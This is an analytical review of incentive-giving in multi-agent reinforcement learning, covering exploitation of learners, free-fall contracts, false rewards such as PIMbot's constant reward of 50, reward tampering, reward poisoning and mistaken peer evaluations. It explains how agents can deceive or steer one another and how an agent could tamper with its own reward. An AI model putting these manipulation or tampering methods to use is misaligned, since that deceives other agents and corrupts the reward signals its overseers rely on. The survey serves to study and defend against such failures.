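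The giver in this experiment also had no reason to be stingy, because its payments were added to the recipient's total without being subtracted from its own. At the cap of 3, each agent would have had a total of 0, which is better than mutual cooperation, even though the game's own rewards added up to −3. The recipient would have done well only if the payment was worth something to it, since otherwise it would have taken −3 and received nothing of value in return.

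### When the giver stops paying

Chelărescu's master's thesis turns the comparison with an outside option into a measurement. For each agent and each episode,

exploitation = max(0, return from independent learning − return with incentives)

The first return comes from a separate experiment in which agents cannot send incentives. Each agent learns by actor-critic, a policy-gradient method with a second network that estimates future returns. The second return comes from LIO agents and includes the incentives they receive, minus those they give. Because the measure takes the maximum with 0, it records losses and ignores gains.

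The measure depends on a good baseline. In the ordinary two-player Escape Room, independent learners both go to the closed door and get −1 each. An agent that pulls the lever without pay also gets −1, so its measured exploitation is 0. The agent at the door could pay anything from 0 to 11 and neither agent would count as exploited. Chelărescu recognised the problem and used a different version of the game to look for exploitation.

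Lowering the reward at the door from 10 to 1.1 makes the average payoff for going there (1.1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −0.3 against a partner that picks each of its three actions equally often, so rushing to the door no longer looks attractive early in training. Both independent learners learned to stay put and finished at 0.

Two LIO agents did cooperate in this game. One went to the door and kept everything it collected there. The other went on pulling the lever even though its partner had stopped rewarding it, and scored less than the 0 it could have had by doing nothing.

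A fair arrangement was barely possible. Chelărescu calls an incentive fair if it at least covers what the recipient gives up by cooperating. The agent at the lever gives up 1, so the payment must be at least 1. The agent at the door collects 1.1, so it would lose by paying more than that. This leaves the two a gain of 0.1 to share, which occasional mistakes can cancel out. Suppose that, in a one-step version of the game, the lever agent sometimes fails to pull and its partner loses 1 at the closed door each time. If it fails one time in eleven, the gains and losses cancel and no payment can leave both agents better off.

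The unpaid agent persists because of how it learns. With the usual kind of policy network and a choice of two actions, the average update away from the worse action is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of choosing that action. This is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 and about 0.01 at *p* = 0.99, so an agent that has almost settled on the lever unlearns it about 25 times more slowly than an undecided one. Meanwhile, each time the giver pays, the charge for paying pushes its payment down. Payments can therefore shrink much faster than the recipient unlearns the lever.

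The same thing had happened in Yang and colleagues' experiments with a version of the Escape Room where only one agent can ever use the door. When both agents were plain learners, the other agent learned to do nothing and got 0. Paired with a LIO giver, it averaged somewhere between −1 and 0. Yang and colleagues explain that payments "need not exceed 1 continually during training", because the recipient explores less and less and may not go back to staying put even when the payments no longer make up for what it loses by moving. By the definition used here, the recipient was exploited, while the pair came close to the best possible joint return of 9. In a single training run of the ordinary two-player game, they also found that the winning agent didn't always need to pay. They suggest that a LIO agent may predict, using its model of the recipient's learning, that a recipient already inclined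 to cooperate needs no reward in some episodes.

A high joint return therefore doesn't show whether each agent gained. Chelărescu also let agents reject rewards, which stopped both the exploitation and the cooperation.

### A giver that pays too much

Losses can also fall on the giver. In Cleanup, the game in which one agent has to clear a river so that apples can grow, Chelărescu found that two LIO agents divided the work but ended with very unequal totals:

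| | With incentives | Independent learners |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that cleans | +100 | +5 |
| Agent that picks apples | −60 | +5 |

Together the agents earned 40 instead of 10. But the picker paid out so much that it finished 65 below its outside option, while the cleaner finished 95 above its own. Chelărescu reports that when the picker tried to pay less, the cleaner stopped cooperating, and the two switched back and forth between the roles. He concludes that LIO failed to find a fair incentive.

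The settings suggest a simpler cause. Chelărescu kept the defaults of Yang and colleagues, so a giver that paid the maximum of 2 at each of the 50 steps would pay 100, exactly the cleaner's total. If it had picked 40 apples, it would finish at −60, because Chelărescu's totals deduct payments in full. The figures fit a giver that did little to limit its payments, as one would expect when its objective includes only a tiny fraction of each one.

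A giver can always pay nothing, so by an argument like the one for recipients, being able to pay shouldn't leave it worse off, provided it counts its payments in full and finds its best policy. The picker in Cleanup didn't count its payments in full. A larger charge for paying might have protected it, but might also have stopped the payments altogether.

These results come from one student's thesis, written under what he describes as constraints of time and resources. It covers two small games, one of which he adjusted so that exploitation would be visible. The thesis shows that both givers and recipients can lose, but not how often they would. The result about unpaid recipients is the better supported of the two because Yang and colleagues had observed the same effect with a different reward at the door. The Cleanup figures may depend heavily on a single parameter.

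### Paying a learner and then stopping

Economists and computer scientists have studied the withdrawal of payment in a simpler setting, where a learner repeatedly faces the same choice and a better-informed party knows roughly how it learns. Suppose an agent can either work, at a cost of 1, or idle, which costs and earns nothing. A giver pays 2 for each round of work in the first 500 of 1,000 rounds, and nothing after that.

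A learning agent might keep a running total of what each action would have earned since the start and pick the action with the higher total. The total for idling is always 0. The total for working rises by 1 each paid round and reaches 500 halfway through. It then falls by 1 each round but stays above 0 until the end. So the agent works through all 500 unpaid rounds and loses everything it earned in the first 500.

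The agent's outside option was also 0, so the agent wasn't exploited as defined here. The giver didn't get a bargain either, because it paid 1,000 for 1,000 rounds of work, and 1 a round is the lowest fixed price the agent would have accepted.

Many learning rules come with a guarantee of this kind. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, a review of the field, defines a learner's regret as the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round. A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round shrinks towards zero as the rounds go by, whatever the sequence of rewards. If eₜ(a) is the environment reward for action *a* in round *t* and iₜ(a) is the incentive for it, then

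total return ≥ maxₐ Σₜ [eₜ(a) + iₜ(a)] − regret ≥ maxₐ Σₜ eₜ(a) − regret

The second step again uses only the assumption that incentives are not negative. But this version lets the giver change its rule at any time, and it doesn't require the learner to have found the best policy. A no-regret learner can work without incentives only until it has used up its earlier surplus plus an allowance for regret. The lever agents above had no such protection, because a policy-gradient learner's fading exploration doesn't limit how long it can keep losing.

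The allowance matters when time is short. One well-known no-regret rule, exponential weights, chooses each action with a probability that grows with the action's past total. Its regret per round is at most

2h√(ln k / n)

where *k* is the number of actions, *n* the number of rounds and *h* the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward. In the example *k* and *h* are both 2. Over 1,000 rounds the learner could fall short by up to about 0.11 a round, and over a million rounds by about 0.003. Even then, the guarantee compares the learner only with fixed actions, and it takes the other agents' behaviour as it was. It doesn't reveal what they would have done if nobody had been paying.

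### What a third action makes possible

With three actions, a giver can do better than its best fixed offer. Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, study a principal, here the giver, that pays an agent a share of the proceeds whenever a project succeeds. A success is worth 1 to the principal. The agent chooses how hard to try:

| Effort | Cost to the agent | Chance of success |
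|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Some | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Full | 1/2 | 1 |

A principal that never changes its offer has two equally good choices. It can pay a third of the proceeds, which is just enough to get some effort, or two thirds, which is just enough to get full effort. Either way, it keeps an average of 1/3 per round.

Now suppose it pays slightly more than two thirds for the first half of the rounds and then nothing. The agent is mean-based, so it rarely plays an action whose past total is well below the best. During the first half it makes a full effort and earns about 1/6 a round. Some effort would have earned almost as much, so by halfway the two have nearly equal totals. When the payments stop, the total for full effort falls by 1/2 a round and the total for some effort by only 1/6. The agent therefore drops to some effort and stays there until the end, losing all it had earned.

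The principal gets 1/3 a round in the first half and 1/2 a round in the second, when it no longer pays wages. It averages 5/12 a round, a quarter more than the best fixed offer would bring. The agent ends with about 0, whereas a fixed offer of 2/3 would have left it with 1/6 a round.

This agent differs from the worker with two actions in how the unpaid action got its good record. The agent credits that action with the payments the action would have earned while the pay was high, even though the agent didn't choose it then. Because of that credit, the agent later works at it for nothing.

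Guruganesh and colleagues call this type of arrangement a free-fall contract because the agent falls through its actions once the payments end. They prove that when contracts pay a fixed share of the proceeds, no other schedule works better for the principal against a mean-based agent. The same holds for more complicated contracts if the principal only scales the whole contract up or down over time. A principal that can change the contract in other ways can sometimes do better.

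In a substantial range of cases, free fall leaves both the agent and the principal better off than the best fixed contract would, and the improvement can be arbitrarily large. This is likely because a principal that would otherwise offer little may find a generous offer worthwhile if it expects free work later. In a repeated auction, by contrast, a seller can adapt its rules so that a mean-based buyer gains nothing.

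The principal has to time the switch well. In the example, the agent's total for some effort reaches 0 at the planned end. If the relationship continues and the principal still doesn't pay, the agent stops trying. Once the relationship has run 25 per cent longer than planned, the principal has earned less than it would have from a fixed offer. Guruganesh and colleagues show that the principal's guaranteed advantage shrinks towards zero as its uncertainty about the end date grows, though some advantage remains at any given level of uncertainty. A recipient could therefore gain some protection by not revealing to the giver when it will leave.

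### Learning rules that limit the damage

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, worked out which learners allow this kind of manipulation in any repeated two-player game. Their benchmark for the other player, the optimizer, is its Stackelberg value, the most it can average by committing to one strategy while the learner gives its best response. A fixed contract is one such commitment. The optimizer can get as close as it likes to its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, and can sometimes get much more than that against a mean-based one.

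Their example involves no payments. The first number in each cell is the optimizer's reward, the second is the learner's, and ε is a small positive number:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, ε | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

No fixed strategy earns the optimizer more than 0. Suppose instead that it plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. During the Top rounds, Left's running total for the learner rises slightly above the others, while Middle's falls to −500. After the switch to Bottom, Left's total soon drops below Right's, and the learner moves to Right. Middle would now earn the learner 1 a round, but its total takes all 500 Bottom rounds to return to 0. So the learner stays with Right, and the optimizer earns 2 a round, almost 1,000 in all.

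A stricter form of regret rules this out. A learner has no swap regret if, for each action, it could not have gained noticeably by playing some other action in all the rounds when it played that one. The learner in the example fails this test because Middle would have earned it 1 in each round when it played Right. As Hartline explains, a no-swap-regret learner starts new totals when it changes to a new action, so totals from earlier rounds can't keep it on that action. The agent under the free-fall contract also fails the test, because making no effort in all the rounds when it made some would have saved it 1/6.

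Deng and colleagues prove that an optimizer can't average noticeably more than its Stackelberg value against a no-swap-regret learner. Conversely, *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that for any learner with substantial swap regret, there is some game in which an optimizer can average much more than that value, although the game may have to give the optimizer a great many actions. No-swap-regret learners needn't be unusual, because a known procedure turns any no-regret rule into a no-swap-regret one.

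The protection is limited, as the worker with two actions shows. With only two actions, every no-regret learner also has no swap regret. The possible substitutions are to replace work with idling, idling with work, or each with the other, and the regret for the last is the sum of the other two. So a no-swap-regret worker may still work 500 rounds unpaid after 500 paid ones. Its total over those 1,000 rounds is 0, the same as if it had idled throughout. The rule stops the giver from getting the work for less than its best fixed price, but doesn't ensure that the worker keeps its early wages.

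A worker with a shorter memory would keep more of its gains. If it looks only at the last 100 rounds, it stops working about 50 rounds after the payments end and keeps roughly 450 of its 500. But a giver that knows this can pay for 51 rounds, skip 49 and repeat. The last 100 rounds then always look slightly profitable, so the worker continues and ends up with about 20. Hartline describes another drawback of adapting quickly. In exponential weights, a high learning rate makes the learner adjust faster but also makes it more sensitive to misleading noise.

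The guarantees also take time to have any effect. In one of Hartline's examples, the optimizer's Stackelberg value is 0, and it gets 1 only when the learner picks an action slightly worse for itself. If that action lowers the learner's payoff by 0.01, an average regret of 0.005 lets the optimizer average 0.5 a round. Learning can be slow for the optimizer as well. According to *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023), an optimizer facing some mean-based learners would need exponentially many rounds to come close even to its Stackelberg value.

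A more serious limitation for agents like those in the Escape Room and Cleanup is that these results concern players that make one choice per round, which affects later rounds only through what the other player learns. An agent in Cleanup makes 50 moves in an episode, and walking to the river changes what it can do next. Hartline notes that games where players move in sequence or hold private information require stronger conditions. None of the LIO experiments used a learner with a guarantee of this kind.

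Protecting each recipient doesn't protect the group either. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) imagine sellers on an online marketplace whose owner knows far more than they do and may be adjusting its rules to maximise its share of their profit. They prove that even if every seller's algorithm has no swap regret, the owner may still gain by changing its behaviour over time. The sellers can prevent this, without knowing what the owner wants, by using algorithms that steer them towards an equilibrium among themselves given the owner's average behaviour. But these algorithms have to compute a Nash equilibrium in every round, and Collina and colleagues show that no fast method can replace them in general, unless a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard is in fact easy. The sellers must also know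 one another's payoffs and all follow the same protocol. With an extra safeguard, a seller whose competitor abandons the protocol still has no swap regret, but the group loses its joint protection.

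## Rewards that are false or worth nothing

A giver can also harm a recipient by sending rewards that mislead it or that nobody can use. Chelărescu treats this as deception and uses two older definitions of the word. Bond and Robinson (1988) define deception as "false communication that tends to benefit the communicator". Whaley (1982) defines it as a "distortion of perceived reality", which a deceiver causes by hiding something real or deliberately conveying something false.

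An agent can use rewards to deceive other agents. It can hide its aim, for instance by rewarding the group as a partner would while competing with it. It can also reward behaviour it knows is bad for the recipient, which in effect persuades the recipient that a poor strategy is in its own interest.

An incentive is only a number, so it cannot be false by itself. It can mislead because the recipient's learning rule treats an incentive of 2 as a gain of 2. If neither the recipient nor whoever it works for can use that 2, the recipient has learned from a gain that never happened. By this standard, a selfish giver can still be honest. An agent may care only about getting the door open, but if it gives the agent at the lever 2 of something useful, that agent is better off.

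### Paying rivals to stay away

Chelărescu's example uses Harvest, the apple-picking game. An agent with unlimited rewards to give could reward its rivals for exploring too little, so that they settle on a poor policy. The giver would then have most of the apples to itself and could even strip the field bare. This is a thought experiment, and Chelărescu does not report testing it.

It matters here whether gifts are deducted from the giver's own reward. An apple is worth 1. Suppose an agent can pick at most one per step. A rival that receives 2 for every step it stands still then earns more than it could by picking. If gifts are not deducted, the giver can send 2 to each of nine rivals at every step and lose nothing, but if they are, it gives up 18 per step and gets back at most 1.

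A rival that knows how much reward it could get by picking won't stay away for less. A giver that rewards its rivals out of its own reward can therefore gain only if the field yields more with one picker than with ten. This is possible in Harvest, because greedy pickers ruin the field, but the rivals then receive at least as much as they would have got by picking.

The protection is weaker for a learner that hasn't yet found out how to pick apples. It earns almost nothing, so a small gift may be enough to keep it still, and it may never discover what it gave up. A transfer also protects the recipient only if the recipient can use it. And a giver with something to gain outside the game may accept a loss inside it.

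Agents in this research can often give rewards with little or no penalty. Two of Lupu and Precup's three gifting rules impose no penalty on the giver, and the penalty in LIO's largest game is tiny.

### Fifty for everything

*PIMbot* tested false rewards on TurtleBot3 robots in the robot simulator Gazebo, running the Escape Room and the Prisoner's Dilemma 10 times each with LIO's settings. In the false-reward attack on the Escape Room, one robot sent the others a reward of 50 whatever they did. That is more than any action in the game earns (the door gives 10) and 25 times the limit that Yang and colleagues set for incentives in the same game. The robots sometimes completed the task during the first 1,800 or so episodes, while they were still exploring, but then the success rate collapsed.

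According to the team, a reward of 50 is so much larger than every other reward that the recipient's total is roughly 50 whatever it does. The policy gradient is then zero, so the policy stops changing.

This doesn't follow. Adding 50 to every action in a one-step game leaves the difference between any two actions exactly as it was. The false reward's contribution to the expected gradient is

E[50 · ∇log π(a)] = 50 · ∇ Σₐ π(a) = 0

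because the probabilities always add up to 1. So the constant adds nothing to the expected gradient, but it doesn't remove anything either. If pulling the lever was better by 1 before the attack, it is still better by 1, and an ordinary learner should still move towards it on average.

But it may move very erratically. Suppose a recipient chooses with equal probability between pulling the lever, for a total of 1, and staying put, for 0. If a single parameter controls this choice, a one-episode estimate of the gradient is either 0.5 or 0, with a mean and standard deviation of 0.25. Adding 50 to both totals makes the estimate either 25.5 or −25. The mean is still 0.25, but the standard deviation is now 25.25, about 100 times as large, so the learner would need about 10,000 times as many episodes to estimate the gradient equally well.

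The plain policy-gradient rule also makes any action more likely if a positive return followed it. When every return is near 50, the learner takes large steps towards whatever it tried and may settle on an arbitrary action early on. It would then succeed only as long as random exploration produced the right combination. Yang and colleagues' agents do take random actions, at a minimum rate that falls steadily during training.

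The length of an episode offers another explanation. In Yang and colleagues' Escape Room, an agent that leaves by the door ends the episode. If the simulated version keeps this rule, leaving also ends the flow of false rewards. Suppose an episode can last up to five steps. A robot that leaves at the first step gets 10 + 50 = 60, and one that stands still for all five gets 250. A robot at the lever has the same reason to keep the door shut, because its partner's exit would stop the payments too. Over T steps, the false rewards add

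50 · (1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹)

to the return, and the robots' behaviour determines T. The "constant" then changes which policy is best, and a perfect learner would also refuse to leave.

Both accounts predict success during exploration and failure afterwards, so the collapse isn't evidence for one over the other. A game with episodes of fixed length would remove the second effect. Subtracting the learner's average return before each update, a common refinement, would remove most of the noise, but the learner would still prefer long episodes.

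The difference affects the remedy. *PIMbot* suggests, without testing it, that robots should keep up some exploration that doesn't depend on their collaboration. That might help a robot that noise has pushed into an arbitrary habit. It wouldn't help one that stays in the room for the rewards another robot sends it, because exploring would only confirm that leaving lowers its total reward. The paper's other main suggestion, also untested, is a central unit that manages the robots' policies and the rewards they exchange.

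This attack may not count as deception under Bond and Robinson's definition. The attacker can't escape either, so the false signal benefits it only if it wanted the group to fail.

### A selfish robot that sped things up

Another of the team's manipulations did less damage. A selfish robot ignored all incoming incentives and learned from environment reward alone, though it still rewarded others by LIO's rule. Groups with such a robot reached the best joint reward in fewer episodes than groups of ordinary LIO agents:

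| Escape Room | All LIO agents | With one selfish robot | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 robots, 1 at the lever | 20,000 | 12,500 | 37.5% |
| 4 robots, 2 at the lever | 14,000 | 10,500 | 25% |

The selfish robot also consistently earned more than the others. The speed is probably due to the roles being settled early. Two LIO agents each reward the other for pulling the lever, so both may drift towards it before one turns to the door. A robot that doesn't respond to incentives has no reason to go to the lever. Its selfishness helps the group in the Escape Room because one agent needs to take the better role. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the selfish robot also reached its own maximum, but an agent does that by defecting against a cooperator, which lowers the joint reward.

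The team also tested attacks through behaviour, in which one robot either did nothing or learned to minimise its own reward. Success fell to zero in the two-robot game and in a four-robot game that needs three at the lever, because both games need every robot. When only two of four robots had to pull, the group had one to spare, and the three cooperating robots still escaped and reached the best joint reward. A spare robot would offer less protection against false rewards, since an attacker can send 50 to it as well.

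### Learning when the reward itself may be wrong

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied the general problem of false rewards for a single agent. In their model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the agent observes. The corruption might come from a broken sensor, a software bug or a deliberate falsehood. One of their examples is an agent in a boat-racing game that circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets for a high score, and lost every race.

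Regret here is the shortfall in true reward compared with an agent that knows the true rewards. If rewards can be corrupted in any way, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with one that looks the same to the agent but has opposite true rewards. Suppose an agent observes a reward of 1 at the lever and 0 in the middle of the room. In one world, these rewards are true. In the other, the true rewards are reversed and corruption swaps them. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way and misses in one whatever it gains in the other.

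An agent can do badly even when corruption is limited. Everitt and colleagues construct cases where at most two states are corrupt, the agent can move freely and most states offer a decent reward. An ordinary learner can still have an average regret of 1 − 1/*n* per step, where *n* is the number of states that might be corrupt. With ten such states, it loses an average of 0.9 per step out of a possible 1. An agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence of the true ones does no better, because it also settles on the state that looks best and finds no evidence there that the reward is false.

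An ordinary learner finds out about a state's reward only by being in that state. To avoid this limitation, Everitt and colleagues let the agent learn about a state without being in it, for example from a supervisor's evaluation in a laboratory or from stories that describe the state. If at most *q* sources are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward from one source known to be safe, or from more than 2*q* sources of unknown quality. With one corrupt source, three are enough, because the two uncorrupted ones form a majority. Everitt and colleagues conclude that agents with several kinds of evidence are likely to be the safest, and compare them to people, who learn values from pleasure and pain, from watching others, from stories and from their parents.

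Ten agents with the same owner may all send the same falsehood, so they could amount to a single source. A bigger problem with applying this result to incentives is that it assumes one true reward that all honest sources report, while LIO agents reward whatever serves themselves. If nine agents in Harvest want the tenth to stay away from the apples, a majority vote will favor staying away, even if none of them conceals anything. The recipient needs sources that bear on its own interest, such as a separate record of its environment reward. That record would show that pulling the lever reduces that reward by 1, but not whether the incentive of 2 is worth anything.

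For agents without extra sources, Everitt and colleagues propose choosing at random among all states with a high observed reward, rather than always choosing the highest. If corrupt states are rare, the agent will probably pick an uncorrupted one. In environments where an agent can stay in any state and good states are plentiful, the average regret is at most 1 − (1 − √*x*)² if a share *x* of states is corrupt. This is about 0.06 if one state in a thousand is corrupt. The method does not help against a giver that sends 50 for everything.

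### When an agent interferes with its own reward

Yang and colleagues pointed to reward tampering as a starting point for preventing the misuse of incentives. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses the term for cases where an agent inappropriately influences the process that produces its reward. The agent might alter the program that computes the reward, the feedback that trains the program, or the program's inputs. In an incentive channel, another agent influences the process, and the recipient is designed to allow this.

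The main example is a small grid where the designer wants an agent to collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks at first. Meeting the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also switch the rewards itself on certain tiles. An ordinary learner uses these tiles to make both rocks and diamonds rewarding, then collects both.

One remedy is for the agent to judge its plans by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by obtaining a more generous one. If the agent takes into account that a new reward function would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks, but if it plans as though its reward function would never change, it doesn't avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds. Neither version suits a recipient of incentives very well, because the first would keep out incentives that could get it out of a social dilemma and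 the second is open to incentives from any giver.

In another remedy, the agent treats what the user provides as evidence of the intended reward. It seeks out a user it knows is trustworthy and disregards a source it knows is not. This is much closer to what a recipient needs, but the designer has to specify how the evidence relates to the intended reward. The agent can't learn this from experience because it never observes the intended reward.

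These remedies assume that an agent's reward function is private, meaning that it can't directly affect the environment. Otherwise, the agent might change its reward function to convince others that it is inclined to cooperate. This assumption is hard to meet when agents learn from one another.

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, show how someone can profit by giving false payoffs to their own learning agent. In their example, two firms let agents decide how much to produce. The price is 1 minus total output, and each unit costs 1/2 to make. If both firms tell their agents the truth, each earns 1/36. If one tells its agent that a unit costs only 3/8, that agent produces more and the other firm's agent learns to produce less. The first firm's real profit rises to 1/32, and the other's falls to 1/64. If both firms misreport as best they can, each earns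 1/50, less than if both were truthful.

The second firm's agent received accurate information about its own payoffs throughout, so checking its rewards would not have exposed the manipulation.

### What it costs to steer a learner

In reward poisoning, an attacker intercepts a learner's rewards and alters them until the learner adopts the policy the attacker wants. Researchers usually measure the attacker's effort by the total size of the alterations.

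*Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker who can change rewards by any amount can steer any learner with near-optimal regret towards a target behaviour. The attacker needs no prior knowledge of the environment, and the total size of its changes over T episodes is of order √T. It leaves the rewards for the target behaviour alone and lowers those for the alternatives. The learner soon avoids the alternatives, so the attacker rarely has to act.

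In the Prisoner's Dilemma, poisoning a learner's rewards can take far less than rewarding it for cooperating. Suppose the learner plays a million rounds against a partner that always cooperates. A giver that rewards it for cooperating has to add more than 1 each time, or about a million in all. A poisoner can instead lower the reward for defecting from 0 to −1.5, which is 0.5 less than the reward for cooperating. If the learner's total regret is 1,000, the square root of a million, it defects at most 2,000 times, so the poisoner removes at most 3,000 in reward.

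A giver that can't send negative incentives can't use this method. It has to keep rewarding the behaviour it wants, unless the recipient has stopped exploring and continues without rewards. If the incentives are deducted from the giver's own reward, steering the recipient therefore uses up much more of that reward.

Limiting the size of rewards or of alterations to them also helps. When both the true and the altered rewards must lie between 0 and 1, Rangi and colleagues show that altering rewards isn't enough for some environments and target policies. An attacker that can also replace the learner's actions can succeed with total tampering of order √T. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calculates thresholds for the size of a single alteration. In one small example, an attacker limited to less than 0.0069 per step can't enforce its target in the long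 run, while a limit of 0.132 is high enough even for an attack that doesn't adapt to the learner's progress.

In some environments, a learner is hard to steer with false rewards even when it has no special defence. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for this in environments where rewards and transitions are linear in a set of known features. The test is whether bounded false rewards can make the target behaviour strictly better than every alternative while leaving that behaviour's own rewards unchanged. If they can, the tampering needed per episode becomes negligible as training goes on. Otherwise, the total tampering needed grows in proportion to the number of episodes. If two actions have identical features, for instance, no linear reward can make one look better than the other. The test also predicted which of several more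 complex tasks would be easier to attack, though the proof doesn't extend to them.

Defences against corrupted rewards have limits. Rangi and colleagues cite a learning rule, BARBAR-RL, whose total regret is of order √T + C², where T is the number of episodes and C is the total corruption. Ignoring constants, a corruption of 100 over a million episodes allows a regret of 11,000, or about 0.01 per episode. A corruption of 1,000 raises the bound to about 1 per episode, and a LIO giver that sends the maximum incentive of 2 at every step reaches that corruption in 500 steps. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) assumes that an attacker can alter rewards only at a random fraction of steps, but a LIO giver can send an incentive at any step.

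There is less work on groups of learners. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how Wu and colleagues used a linear programme to find the smallest attack on cooperative agents that learn from stored data. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) lists multi-agent attacks from 2023 and one from 2024 on federated learning, where several learners pool their results.

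Most of this theory is about an intruder who alters rewards sent by someone else. An agent in an incentive channel is allowed to send rewards, so a detector that checks for changes in transit would miss a false incentive.

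## Honest givers with mistaken judgement

An honest giver can still teach a recipient the wrong thing. In Cleanup, the apple picker benefits from a clean river, so it gains by rewarding agents that clean it. Whether those rewards lead to a clean river depends on how well the picker can tell who cleaned, what they did and how much the work was worth.

Suppose the picker can't see the river. It sees apples growing and gives 1 to each of the two agents that went to the river. If one stops cleaning and the other carries on, apples still grow and both still get 1. The payments have therefore created a second social dilemma, because neither agent gains by cleaning as long as the other does it, and if the work takes any effort, each would rather leave it to the other.

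A picker that can see the river may still reward the wrong action, such as entering the water or firing the cleaning beam, instead of removing waste. It can also misjudge the size of the reward. If an agent gives up 1 by cleaning, a reward of 0.8 is too small to change its behaviour, while a reward of 5 may draw agents out of the orchard when the river is already clean enough. In all these cases the reward reflects what the giver believes, but the recipient learns from it exactly as it would from a dishonest one.

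### Paying for shots that miss

Yang and colleagues tested how well a LIO giver judges cleaning. At intervals during training on the smaller Cleanup map, they placed the apple picker with three agents that followed fixed scripts. One moved about in the river without cleaning, one cleaned successfully, and one fired the cleaning beam but missed the waste. The researchers averaged the rewards the picker gave over 20 episodes.

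After 10,000, 30,000 and 35,000 episodes of training, the picker rewarded successful cleaning significantly more than misses. After 40,000 episodes it also rewarded misses. Yang and colleagues think it may have "forgotten" the difference because its real partner had by then settled into cleaning without misses.

LIO's update rule makes this plausible, because it uses only actions that the partner took in the latest episode. If the partner never misses, the update includes no misses. The penalty for giving rewards doesn't help either, because it covers only rewards that the giver gave during training. A hit and a miss are the same action, firing the beam, and the giver can tell them apart only from the image it receives. As training adjusts the giver's reward for hits, its reward for misses can change too.

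A recipient could gain from this even if the reward for a miss were smaller than for a hit. Suppose the giver gives a reward of 1 for a hit and 0.6 for a miss, and the cleaner needs one step to get into position and another to fire. Over 50 steps, hitting earns it 25, while firing from the same spot at every step earns it 30 and leaves the river dirty. The giver's data would then contain misses again, and the giver would learn that they bring no apples, so the recipient would gain only until the giver lowered the reward for misses. A cleaner that has stopped exploring might never discover this, and the scripted agents couldn't show whether a learner would.

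Yang and colleagues suggest having the recipient act randomly often enough that it keeps making mistakes. They point to the Escape Room, where rewards stayed correct to the end. But some random actions waste the recipient's time, and the researchers also attribute one steady cleaner's temporary lapse to continual exploration.

### Peer evaluation as reward

A LIO giver has to work out which actions deserve payment. It would be simpler for an agent to report how well things are going for itself and leave the others to learn from that. Hostallero, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Inducing Cooperation through Reward Reshaping based on Peer Evaluations*, built such a system. After every step, agent *k* sends its peers the signal

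zₖ = rₖ + γQₖ(o′, u′) − Qₖ(o, u)

Here rₖ is k's environment reward, and Qₖ(o, u) is the return k expected when it saw *o* and took action *u*. The middle term is the discounted return k expects from the new situation. The signal is positive if the step went better than k expected and negative if it went worse. Each recipient averages the signals from its peers, multiplies the average by a weight β and adds the result to its own reward.

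Hostallero and colleagues show the effect in a Prisoner's Dilemma with different payoffs from those used so far:

| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward for cooperating | 3 | 0 |
| Original reward for defecting | 4 | 1 |
| Reshaped reward for cooperating | 3.11 | 0.10 |
| Reshaped reward for defecting | 1.11 | −1.90 |

Cooperating is now better by 2 whatever the other agent does, just as it would be if the two agents' rewards were added together. An agent that cooperates gives up 1 and raises the other's reward by 3. The expectation that each agent subtracts depends on its own action and not on its partner's, so it doesn't affect which option is better for the partner. In a one-step game, peer evaluation therefore makes each agent treat the other's reward as part of its own.

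The method assumes that reports are honest. Agents send the signal as they compute it, and recipients add it without checking it. An agent that exaggerated its disappointments would get more consideration than an honest one. Hostallero and colleagues designed the method for what they call semi-cooperative tasks, in which agents have separate rewards but are willing to cooperate. The weight β represents how willing they are.

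Honest reports can mislead too, because the signal measures how the sender fared, not who was responsible. If one neighbour takes something that *k* needed, all of *k*'s peers receive the same complaint. Hostallero and colleagues note that an agent learns little about its own actions when too many peers send it signals, and that signals spread too slowly when too few do. In a game where eight agents in a ring pass gems to one another, evaluations from the two immediate neighbours worked better than evaluations from the left neighbour alone or from all agents up to two places away.

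In the same game, a sender can misjudge an action by considering only its immediate effect. Sharing a gem lowers the reward of both the agent that shares it and the agent that receives it by 1, though it may help them reach their targets later. In one variant, agents reported their immediate reward instead of comparing the outcome with their long-run expectations. Their performance fell after the first quarter of training, which Hostallero and colleagues attribute to the variant's emphasis on short-term penalties.

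Mistaken evaluations can also spread between agents. In the full method, each agent has one network that chooses actions and learns from the reshaped reward, and another that produces evaluations and learns only from environment reward. In a variant with a single network, the evaluations an agent sent depended on those it had received. Both versions were tested in a hunting game where at least three agents must surround their prey and moving uses up energy. When the rewards favoured either all-out hunting or saving energy, agents with two networks hunted, while those with one mostly saved their energy. Hostallero and colleagues suspect that bad evaluations early in training kept passing from agent to agent until the end. The experiments used only five or six runs, but the two-network design does keep the evaluations an agent sends from depending on those it receives.

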